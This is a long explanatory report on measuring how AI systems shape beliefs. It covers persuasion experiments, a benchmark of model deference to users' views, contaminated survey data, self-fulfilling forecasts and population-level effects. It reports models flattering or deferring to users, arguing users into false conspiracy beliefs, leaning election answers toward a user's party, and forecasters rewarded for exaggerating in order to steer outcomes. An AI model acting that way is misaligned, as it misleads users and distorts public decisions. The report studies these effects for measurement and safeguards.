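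Trust in AI also made people easier to persuade in either direction. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the gap between people whose AI argued for a theory and those whose AI argued against it widened by 5.4 points. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, perhaps because experience had made them more cautious. The main weakness of this evidence is that participants rated AI in general after one conversation, before learning whether the AI they talked to had deceived them. A better test would be to tell people how often each of several sources had been right, then check whether their trust changed to match.

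### Speed of correction

A society with many false beliefs may still be healthy if it corrects them quickly. One indicator of epistemic erosion is therefore a false belief's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its believers once good evidence against it is public. If 40% of depositors believe a rumour when the regulator refutes it and 20% believe it a week later, the half-life is one week. If AI lengthened this to two weeks, the total time people spent believing the rumour after the refutation would double, assuming a steady decline, but a survey on the day of the refutation would show no difference.

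Costello and his co-authors corrected the AI's false claims in a second conversation straight after the first. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. Every misled person got an individual correction within minutes, so this doesn't measure how quickly a society would correct such beliefs.

Whether corrections spread depends partly on what people tell others. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than nine points, an increase that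 could be due to chance.

Private beliefs moved by similar amounts in both directions, so people may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe. Such caution would help a society correct itself. But nobody actually published anything, and a person can act on a false belief about her bank without posting it.

### A standard for political opinions

Researchers can judge a change in belief about chemtrails against the facts, but facts alone can't settle whether to raise a tax. DeliberationBench proposes judging an AI's influence on such questions by comparing it with the influence of a *deliberative poll*, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts with opposing views. The organisers measure participants' opinions before and after.

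Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting, energy, taxes and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans talk to an AI that had not been told to persuade them. A randomly chosen quarter, the control group, talked about travel, and the rest discussed the policies.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals and the others, but was absent in the control group. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the AIs' influence was broadly desirable.

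On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 in the polls but barely changed (+0.03) after the AI conversations. Opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, though the difference from the control group could be due to chance. Hewitt and his co-authors suggest that the AIs may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

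They acknowledge several objections to using the polls as a standard:

- The organisers choose the reading material and cannot do so from a completely neutral position.
- The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and people in other traditions may not share it.
- Old polls become outdated as facts and opinions change, which is why the researchers left out immigration.
- An AI might give people better information than the poll did, and the comparison would then count its better influence against it.

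Another objection is that DeliberationBench is supposed to judge how people change their minds, but it compares only the results. An AI could flatter people into the same conclusions the citizens reached by arguing. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that AI-made agreement may lack the civic learning that gives agreement its value. The comparison also depends on which proposals rise or fall most, so an AI that shifted every opinion twice as far in the same direction would show the same correlation.

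Other standards have similar problems. A standard based on facts cannot settle questions of value, and one based on users' own approval would favour an AI that flatters them. DeliberationBench is therefore more useful for detecting possible problems than for certifying that there are none. If an AI moved people in the opposite direction from the citizens, and in a way that benefited its developer, that would be a good reason to investigate. Hewitt and his co-authors advise against training models to score well on it.

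### Deference in the model

Two of the researchers behind DeliberationBench also helped to develop the Pander Score, an index of *epistemic deference*. It measures how far an AI's support for a factual claim depends on what the user seems to believe. Botas and colleagues wrote prompts about 349 claims, with the user sounding sceptical, neutral or convinced. They screened out prompts that gave the AI new evidence, since changing one's mind in response to evidence isn't deference. Other AI models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each answer implied. For each claim, the researchers fitted the line

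logit(AI's probability) = α + β × logit(user's probability)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The score is the average β multiplied by 100. At zero, the AI's answer does not depend on the user's view, and at 20 it moves about a fifth as far as the user's view does.

| Model, August 2026 | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
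| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose an AI with a score of 28 treats a claim as 50% likely when talking to an undecided user. With a user who seems 80% sure, its answer would imply about 60%. With a score of 70, it would imply about 72%. All the models deferred more when the user gave them a task, such as writing a report that assumes the claim is true. For these tasks, the researchers counted only prompts where accuracy clearly mattered to the user or others.

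The index measures only the model, so a high score doesn't show that users' beliefs became less accurate. A low score doesn't prove a good influence either, since an AI that never changed its position, even when shown new evidence, would also score near zero. The test covers only single exchanges in English. The scores vary with which AI acts as judge, although the ranking hardly changes.

A low score may also harm the population. A deferential AI leaves people's differing errors uncorrected, while one that gives everybody the same answer makes people more accurate when it is right but correlates their errors when it is wrong. Measuring erosion therefore requires data on users' beliefs as well as the model's score.

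### Damaged instruments

Much of the evidence comes from online surveys and published text, and AI is changing both. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites studies that found AI-generated text in new Wikipedia articles, scientific writing and *crowd work*, the small paid online tasks that include many surveys. If AI tools write a fifth of the answers in an experiment and the treatment does not affect those answers, a real shift of 10 points among the human respondents will appear as 8.

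AI-written answers can also make a population look more uniform than it is. Suppose one model writes 200 of 1,000 survey answers, all with identical errors, while the errors in the other answers are unrelated. The average correlation between two answers is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The survey would appear to contain only about 24 independent people by the earlier formula, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

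Automated text affected the WildChat results too. The researchers removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked like automated use of the website. For GPT-3.5, the diversity of all concepts fell over time when these conversations were included and rose when they were removed.

Deleting AI-written answers can introduce a different error. Someone who asks an assistant what to put in a survey may also ask it how to vote, in which case her answer reflects the assistant's real influence on her. Researchers could interview a random part of the sample in person, without devices, and compare those answers with the online ones. A large difference would show that the online survey measures something other than what people believe on their own, but it would not show which set of answers better predicts how they will act.

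The lack of a baseline from before AI is harder to fix. Researchers can repeat old survey questions about what people believe, but they can't measure how strongly people's errors correlated or how quickly rumours faded in 2021 unless someone collected suitable data then. Even where records exist, as on the Ethereum website, a decline may have started before AI arrived. People who avoid AI are an imperfect control group because they read and talk to people who use it. A survey begun now could detect further erosion, but its baseline would include whatever AI has already changed.

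## Test whether an AI's forecast brought about its own outcome

An AI's forecasts can keep coming true because it predicts well, or because people and software act on the forecasts in ways that produce the outcome. A *performative forecast* is one whose publication changes the outcome it is about. A calibration test can't detect whether a forecast was performative, because it only compares forecasts with what happened after people had seen them.

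### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary bank that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. The rumour is false at first, but the withdrawals make it true. Whoever started it can then cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right all along. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

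A forecast can also prevent its own outcome. Merton called such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy", and others call it self-defeating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. An inaccurate forecast may therefore have had a large effect. If a school predicts that 30% of a group of pupils will drop out, gives them extra help and loses only 10%, the help may have caused the error of 20 percentage points.

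Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes a self-fulfilling belief from a merely correct one. Suppose a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted, and the pupil does well. The teacher may have recognised real talent, or may have produced the result by giving the pupil harder work and more encouragement. To tell which, we have to ask how the pupil would have done if the teacher had thought him mediocre. Similarly, for an AI, we have to ask whether a different forecast, or none, would have led to a different outcome.

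Merton required the belief to be false at the start, but Biggs drops this condition because there may not yet be a fact that makes the belief true or false. If police expect a crowd to be violent and attack it, and the crowd fights back, it may make no sense to ask whether the crowd was peaceful beforehand. We can still ask whether it would have gone home quietly if the police had held back. Forecasts are often like this, since the outcome may not be settled when the AI makes them.

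Some performative forecasts affect events without changing what anyone believes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) describes a lender that charges higher interest to people its model predicts will default, which makes default more likely. If software sets the interest rate, this can happen without anyone believing the prediction or even seeing it. Showing that a forecast caused its outcome therefore establishes an effect on events, but an investigator still has to find out how much of that effect went through belief.

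### How a forecast can cause an outcome and be exactly right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, challenged him in separate papers in 1954. They argued that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it.

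Here is an invented example. An AI forecasts what share of a town's voters will support a proposal. Some people like to vote with the majority, so the result depends on p, the share that the public expects:

outcome = 0.30 + 0.5p

Left alone, people expect 20% support, and the outcome is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 40%. If the AI publishes 40% and everyone believes it, the outcome is 50%, so the forecast is wrong. To be right, the AI needs a forecast that equals the outcome it produces:

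p = 0.30 + 0.5p, so p = 0.60

If the AI publishes a forecast of 60% support, people expect 60%, and 60% vote for the proposal. The forecast is accurate, but it also raised support by 20 points and turned a defeat into a victory. Someone who knew only the forecast and the result might conclude that the AI had merely predicted the vote well.

Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*. Let R(p) be the outcome when the public forecast is p, with both between 0 and 1. A fixed point must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The gap R(p) − p is zero or positive at p = 0, because the outcome can't be below 0, and zero or negative at p = 1, because the outcome can't be above 1. Since the gap changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which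 extends this result to several quantities at once.

If the chance of an outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever the published chance of failure reaches 50%. The actual chance of failure is 70% without a rescue and 10% with one. Any published forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high.

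In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that a forecaster can get round this by randomising. In the regulator example, the AI could publish 49.9% two-thirds of the time and 50% the rest of the time. Across many such banks, about half would fail (⅔ × 70% + ⅓ × 10%), so forecasts of roughly 50% would look well calibrated. A test that separated the two forecasts would find failure rates of about 70% and 10%, so Perdomo's guarantee covers only a set of tests chosen in advance. The method doesn't require knowledge of how people will react, and it can work with about as much data as ordinary prediction often needs.

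The 1954 argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but to find it, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If only half the voters in the town believe the AI and the rest go on expecting 20%, a forecast of 60% produces an outcome of 50%. The correct forecast is then about 47%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

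There can also be more than one correct forecast. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding traffic. Suppose that 5% of depositors will withdraw their money if people expect fewer than 30% to do so, and that 95% will withdraw otherwise. A forecast of either 5% or 95% will come true if people believe it. Accuracy alone gives an AI no reason to choose one over the other, but its choice decides whether the bank survives.

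### When accuracy rewards influence

Machine learning long assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data it predicts. In 2020 Perdomo and several co-authors proposed a framework called *performative prediction*, which drops this assumption. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, summarise it. If θ is a model and D(θ) is the data that appear once people are using that model, its *performative risk* is its average error on those data:

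PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model appears twice in this formula, so a developer can reduce the error either by learning to predict the current population better or by steering that population towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that its own use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which measures each model on the data that its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because nothing in the data contradicts them, even if another model would have had a lower performative risk.

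An AI can reach a stable forecast without anyone intending it to influence people. Suppose the town votes every year on a similar proposal, voters believe each forecast, and the AI always publishes the previous result as its next forecast. It starts with 40%, and 50% vote for the proposal. The next year it publishes 50%, and 55% vote for it. The results then rise to 57.5%, 58.8% and so on towards 60%. It looks as if public opinion is drifting upwards for unrelated reasons and the AI is correcting its mistakes.

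This process converges because a one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome by only half a point. Perdomo and his co-authors proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function has a suitable shape. With stronger reactions, retraining may never settle. For example, if drivers avoid a bridge so consistently that a share 1 − p of them cross it when the forecast is p, a forecast of 30% leads to 70% crossing. The next day's forecast of 70% leads to 30%, and the forecasts alternate forever, although 50% would have been correct.

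A stable forecast may not score best. Suppose the AI instead forecasts the chance of a yes-or-no event, and this chance follows the same formula, 0.30 + 0.5p. Without a forecast, people think the event has a 20% chance, and its real chance is 40%. The table shows the Brier score (lower is better) for three possible forecasts.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of the event | Change caused by the forecast | Brier score |
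|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | +10 points | 0.26 |
| 60% | 60% | +20 points | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | +40 points | 0.20 |

The forecast of 100% gets the best score although it is 20 points too high, because it makes the event more certain and nearly certain events are easier to predict. This gain outweighs the penalty for exaggerating. Without performativity, the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The title *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* indicates that such rules lose this advantage when the forecast affects the outcome.

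Developers can remove this incentive to exaggerate. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose training ignores the effect of its answers on the world. As their title suggests, this training leads the oracle to a fixed point, which is 60% in the example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also proposes that no training signal should reach the AI through the consequences of its published predictions. This removes the reward for steering people, but a forecast of 60% still raises the chance of the event by 20 points. If several forecasts would come true, the designers also need a rule for choosing which to publish.

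Perdomo shows that a forecast can pass every reasonable calibration test and still be useless. Imagine an event whose chance always equals the published forecast. If the AI publishes 50% every time, the event happens half the time and the AI is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If it instead published either 0% or 100%, it would be right every time. Someone who saw only the AI's record might then believe that it is a great predictor with no influence on events.

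The consequences can be serious in medicine. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) cites work by van Amsterdam and colleagues on how accurate models can produce harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that frail patients will die even if doctors treat them. If the doctors then stop treating them, more of them die, and the model's measured accuracy improves.

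### How far a forecaster could steer people

A forecast can change events only if someone sees it or software uses it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that every prediction about people is performative. Grunberg and Modigliani had already distinguished private forecasts from public ones. The effect of a public forecast also depends on how many people it reaches and how much they trust it.

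*Performative power* measures the largest effect a firm could have. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define it as

P = max over f of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where f is an action the firm could take, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm took that action. The function "dist" measures how different the two are, and the average is over all users. In the vote example, an AI that could publish any figure could raise support from 40% to 80% by forecasting 100%, or lower it to 30% by forecasting 0%. If nobody moves against the trend, its power is therefore 40 points. If it could publish only forecasts that come true, its power would be 20 points.

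Investigators can't test every action a system could take, but testing any one of them gives a lower bound on how much the system can change what people do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 online experiment in which a browser extension randomly reordered search results. Consistently ranking the first result lower could reduce its clicks by as much as 66%.

They use this 66% figure in a thought experiment about a price-comparison website. They assume that 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google and that 70% of those visits occur while the site is among the top two results. They also assume that the effect on the second result is a fifth smaller than on the first, and cautiously apply the smaller effect to both. Under these assumptions, Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Only the 66% comes from the experiment, so the 30%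 estimate depends on how realistic the other assumptions are.

The search experiment measured an effect on behaviour, but clicks alone do not show whether that effect came from what users believed. People may click on the first result because they believe it is the best or because they see it first. To find out, researchers would also have to ask users which result they considered best.

Competition can reduce a firm's power to steer its users. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss, competition between just two firms with perfectly interchangeable services reduces each firm's power to zero, because users can leave a firm that tries to steer them. Competition may not limit the influence of forecasts in the same way. If two competing assistants both publish 60%, a voter who switches between them will expect the same result.

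### Separate a prediction from the facts behind it

An investigator will often have only past data, such as a lender's records of borrowers, predictions and defaults. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors explain why these records may not show what the predictions caused. A model normally calculates each prediction from facts about the borrower, so two people with the same facts get the same prediction. The records therefore never show how someone with the same facts would have fared with a different prediction.

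Suppose the only relevant fact is a borrower's debt, x, and the model's prediction on some scale of risk is also x. In the records, each extra unit of debt goes with a rise of 0.8 in the actual risk of default. Debt alone might account for the whole rise, or debt might account for 0.3 and the prediction for the other 0.5, because a higher prediction raises the interest rate. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right.

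If the lender switched to a model that halved every prediction, the risk per unit of debt would stay at 0.8 under the first explanation but fall to 0.55 (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) under the second. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors identify three situations in which past data can show which explanation is correct.

In the simplest one, the model adds random noise to its predictions, so borrowers with the same debt get different predictions, and comparing those borrowers reveals the effect. In simulations, even a little noise was enough. But a lender would then be charging people different interest rates at random, which regulators may not allow. And if the noise is confined to a narrow range, we can only estimate what would happen under models that make similar predictions.

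The effect can also be visible if the model is *overparameterised*, meaning its formula is more complicated than the real relationship between the facts and the outcome. Suppose it predicts a risk of x + x² for someone with debt x, while debt itself raises the risk in a straight line. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the predictions. If the actual risk is 0.8x + 0.5x², each unit of predicted risk adds 0.5 to the actual risk, which leaves 0.3 for each unit of debt. If debt itself had a curved effect, the investigator would wrongly attribute that curve to the predictions.

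Finally, many models give only labels, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Borrowers just above and just below the cut-off are almost identical but receive different labels. If 12% of those just below it default and 17% of those just above it do, the "high risk" label probably raises the default rate by about five percentage points. Economists call this comparison a *regression discontinuity design*. To apply the result to borrowers far from the cut-off, an investigator must assume that the label has the same effect on everyone.

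All three methods need a record of the predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors note that few public datasets include one. For an AI assistant, this would mean keeping a log of what it forecast, when, and to whom. The researchers tested the methods on real census data with simulated effects, so the results show that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but not how often that happens in practice. When none of the three conditions held, including the recorded predictions in the statistical model made its results worse.

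Researchers have used this approach on a system that warns Wisconsin schools which pupils may drop out. If the warnings work, they should be self-defeating, so a flagged pupil should be more likely to stay at school than a similar pupil who wasn't flagged. If every flagged pupil dropped out, that would suggest that nobody had managed to help them.

Past data can also mislead if they come only from people who already use the AI. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worst case in which an app's existing users do what it predicts while the wider population does the opposite. The app then looks most accurate to its developers when it is least accurate for everyone else. The paper illustrates its results with data on jobseekers assigned to training. It also proves a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from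 it. In the town's vote, for example, an AI that publishes a forecast of 60% every year will never observe the 40% result that would have happened without the forecast.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) addresses the related problem of drawing statistically valid conclusions from data that the predictions have already changed. But most of these methods rely on many separate predictions about different people. A national forecast that everyone sees at once provides only one observation, and there is no similar country where the AI made a different forecast to compare it with.

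### Hold back some forecasts

The most reliable test is to withhold some forecasts at random and compare the outcomes. Biggs describes a medical version, in which all patients receive a painkiller through a drip but only some know when they are getting it. Any difference in pain between the two groups comes from knowing about the treatment, because the drug is the same. An AI could likewise calculate a forecast for every pupil but show teachers only a random selection. If, among pupils with the same predicted risk, 20% drop out when teachers see the forecast and 30% when they do not, showing the forecast prevents ten dropouts per 100 pupils.

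Biggs warns that experiments often underestimate the effect of belief, because people who know they are in a study doubt what researchers tell them. One angina operation turned out to have no physical benefit, but patients who received it from enthusiastic surgeons had felt more relief than patients who later received a sham operation in a trial. A forecast labeled "experimental" may similarly influence people less than the same forecast from a trusted assistant.

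The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed building this kind of withholding into an AI's training. In his design, called a *counterfactual oracle*, a random draw decides whether anyone will read the AI's answer before the AI gives it. If nobody will, the answer stays sealed until the outcome is known, and the AI is then scored on its accuracy. If people read the answer, the AI gets no score. Influencing readers therefore can't raise its score, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which is 40% in the vote example.

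The sealed occasions also provide a control group. Suppose 500 similar towns hold votes, the oracle's forecast stays sealed in 50 of them, and results typically differ between towns by 10 points. In the other 450, the public forecast is 40% and support should average 50%, compared with 40% in the sealed towns. The study would measure this 10-point effect to within about three points, or nearly nine if only five towns had sealed forecasts.

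A counterfactual oracle has several drawbacks. If it seals one answer in 100, developers can use only about one question in 100 for training. Sealing a storm warning can also do harm. And because the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, the forecast may be wrong once people read it. For example, the oracle forecasts 40%, people react, and the outcome is 50%. For warnings, this can be an advantage, since a city planning its flood defences wants to know how bad the flood would be if nobody prepared for it.

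The design also works only if sealing an answer removes the AI's influence. This can fail if people remember earlier forecasts. Suppose an ordinary AI published 60% last year, and voters still expect 60% this year. The outcome will be 60% even if this year's answer stays sealed, so the counterfactual oracle will learn to predict 60%. That answer would be correct for a year without a new forecast, but the old forecast's influence would look like a fact about the voters. The same problem would arise if a rival AI published its own forecast, or if people had grown dependent on forecasts and behaved differently without one.

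*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines an alternative that doesn't require anyone to withhold answers. A conditional forecast states what will happen *if* something else does, as when climate scientists predict temperatures for different levels of pollution. In the vote example, the AI could forecast support for every level that people might expect, such as 40% if they expect 20% and 60% if they expect 60%. Publishing this forecast may change what people expect, but that won't make it false if it affects votes only through those expectations. If it also prompts opponents to campaign harder, support will be lower at every level of expectation, and the conditional forecast will be wrong.

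## Estimate the effect on a whole population

A conversation that changes many minds among paid volunteers may hardly affect a country where few people would agree to have it. The simplest estimate of an AI's effect on a whole population multiplies three numbers:

population effect = share of people reached × share of those who engage × average effect on those who engage

Kalla's eight-week field experiment gives two effects to use in this formula. On a question with two possible answers, one openly persuasive conversation shifted responses by 21 percentage points, and hidden persuasion during ordinary use shifted them by 1 point. If a campaign reached 20% of adults and a tenth of those reached had the open conversation, 2% of all adults would have it, and the population would shift by 2% × 21 = 0.42 points. If 60% of adults used an assistant with a hidden bias, the shift would be 60% × 1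 = 0.6 points, which is larger even though the effect per person is much smaller. But the true effect of hidden persuasion may be zero, in which case the biased assistant would not shift the population however many people used it.

The shares in this example are assumptions, and the real ones are uncertain. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey. A 1-point effect among users would add between 0.08 and 0.4 points to the population average. About 65% of Americans come across AI summaries in search engines at least sometimes, and counting them as users would raise the figure to 0.65 points.

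Most voters who get a text from a campaign don't reply. A partner in one US firm told KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so only 0.5–2% of everyone who gets a message has an exchange that long. Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million voters before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 and received over 10,000 replies, or about 0.9%. If the bot had won over 5% of the people who replied, the candidate would have gained about 500 votes. Nobody measured whether it did, and some of the replies may have been requests to stop.

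### What it costs to persuade a voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and their co-authors compared chatbots with adverts on price. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The rise was about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later, and the researchers used the 5 points as the lasting effect.

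They then paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with the bot. The adverts cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations, which comes to $3.68 each once computing costs are added. If 5% of these conversations persuade someone, each persuaded person costs $3.68 / 0.05 = $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, lowered it to $48.

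For video adverts on YouTube, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views. They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest figure, 1%, which gave an effect of 0.05 percentage points and a cost of (50 / 1,000) / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter.

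So the comparison of $48–74 with $100 assumes that chatbots keep their whole survey effect while adverts keep a hundredth of theirs. The table shows how these prices change under other assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per person persuaded by adverts | Cost per person persuaded by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341–526 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–123 |
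| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |

Chatbots are cheaper than adverts only if conversations keep a share of their survey effect at least 48 to 74 times as large as the share adverts keep. Even if conversations kept all of their effect, adverts would have to keep less than about 2% of theirs for chatbots to be cheaper. Conversations might keep a larger share, because a person who accepts an invitation to chat has chosen to pay attention, while someone waiting for a video to start may look away. But in the study, the Prolific volunteers were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people who came through Meta, so conversations probably wouldn't keep all of their effect. At the experts' median figure, adverts would be far cheaper than chatbots even if conversations kept their full effect.

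The "persuaded voter" in these estimates is also someone who changed her mind about a policy, and she may not change her vote.

Nearly all of the $3.68 paid for people's attention and only about five cents for computing, so cheaper AI would hardly lower the cost. Attention was also scarce, as only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. Showing that advert to 130 million American adults would yield an estimated 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded people, or 0.04% of those who saw it.

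### Friends, rivals and time

The simple estimate leaves out *spillovers*, the effects on people who did not use the AI but were reached through others who did. Suppose each person the AI persuades then persuades r others on average, and each of those does the same. The total effect is 1 + r + r² + … times the direct effect, which equals 1 / (1 − r) times the direct effect when r is below 1. If r is 0.2, the campaign's effect rises from 0.42 points to 0.53. If r is 1 or more, the belief keeps spreading until no one is left who might accept it, which is roughly what happens in a bank run.

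*A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* found that texts from friends raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among the people they reached (95% interval 1.2 to 15.3). The study used data from 2018 and did not involve AI. The friends were volunteers in an organised effort, so we can't use the result to estimate how many people would pass on something a chatbot had told them.

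Rival persuaders lower the estimate. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that AI content produced for both sides of an argument will cancel out. If a rival campaign has equally effective conversations with 1.5% of adults, the first campaign's lead shrinks from 0.42 points to about 0.1.

A single assistant can also push different users in opposite directions. For the CITP Blog audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the audit measured answers rather than beliefs. If such answers influence readers, the beliefs of Democrats and Republicans would move further apart while the average belief in an evenly divided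 country stayed the same. An estimate for a population should therefore give the effect on each group as well as the average.

AI may also replace persuasion that people would have encountered anyway. In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody can translate effects per conversation into a net effect on society without knowing how often this happens. Their AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points and professional canvassers by about 7, so an AI conversation that replaces one with a canvasser adds only about 6 points.

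Some of the persuasion also fades before the event. In the British experiments that Vanguard reported, about half of the effect remained after a month. If the effect halves every month and a campaign spreads its conversations evenly over the three months before an election, an average of 42% of the effect will remain on polling day. That reduces an effect of 0.42 points to 0.18. At the American rate, with one third remaining after each month, it falls to 0.12.

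Repeated conversations can offset some of this. If a voter has one conversation a month and half of the accumulated effect survives each month, the total approaches twice the effect of one conversation (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Later conversations may add less because she has heard the arguments before, or more if she has come to trust the assistant. The 1-point figure for hidden persuasion already covers eight weeks of use, so multiplying it by the number of conversations would count repetition twice.

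### Effects that reach everyone

Comparing users with non-users can miss most of an AI's effect. Suppose 60% of a town trusts the local bank before an assistant starts warning people about it. Trust falls to 50% among the half of residents who use the assistant, and to 53% among the others, who hear the warning from neighbours and read about it in the newspaper. The gap between the two groups is 3 points, but the assistant lowered trust across the town by an average of 8.5 points.

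Some effects create no difference between people who use AI and people who don't. If politicians drop a policy because an AI advised them to, or a newspaper closes because its readers have switched to AI summaries, both groups live with the result. An experiment that randomly assigns individuals to use AI or not will therefore show no effect, however large the sample.

Researchers can measure part of the missing effect by randomising whole towns. They could offer the assistant to everyone in some towns, to a random half of residents in others, and to nobody in the rest. They could then measure the spillover by comparing residents who weren't offered the assistant in the half-offered towns with residents of the towns where nobody was. This still misses effects that reach the whole country, because all the towns have the same government and much the same television.

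### Why similar friends look like mutual influence

Without such an experiment, an investigator might look for spillovers by checking whether people whose neighbours doubt the bank tend to doubt it themselves. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed why this often fails. He called the difficulty the *reflection problem* because it resembles watching a person and her mirror image move together without knowing which one moves the other.

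Suppose the chance that a resident doubts the bank is

doubt = a + b × (average doubt in her town) + c × (share of her town that uses the AI) + d × (her own use)

where her own use is 1 or 0. Here b is the influence of her neighbours' doubts, and d is the effect of using the AI herself. Living among AI users may also affect her in ways that don't depend on their doubts, for instance through AI-written posts on a local forum, and c stands for this. But the average doubt in a town itself depends on how many residents use the AI. Substituting that average into the equation leaves only two effects that the data can reveal. One is d, and the other is the effect of the share of users around her:

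(c + bd) / (1 − b)

Suppose both turn out to be 10 points. Perhaps b is 0.5 and c is zero, so that doubt spreads from person to person. Or b may be zero and c 10 points, so that doubt doesn't spread and the forum posts produce the effect instead. The two explanations fit the data equally well, but they imply different results for a regulator who reassures enough people to lower the town's average doubt by one point. The improvement will spread until it reaches two points in the first case, and will stay at one in the second.

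The AI's total effect is the same in both cases. Giving it to everyone in a town that didn't have it raises doubt by 10 + 10 = 20 points. An investigator who only wants this total can find it by assigning the AI to towns at random. She needs to separate b from c only if she wants to know how the AI produced the effect. To do that, she could correct the beliefs of a few randomly chosen residents and see whether their neighbours' doubts fall too.

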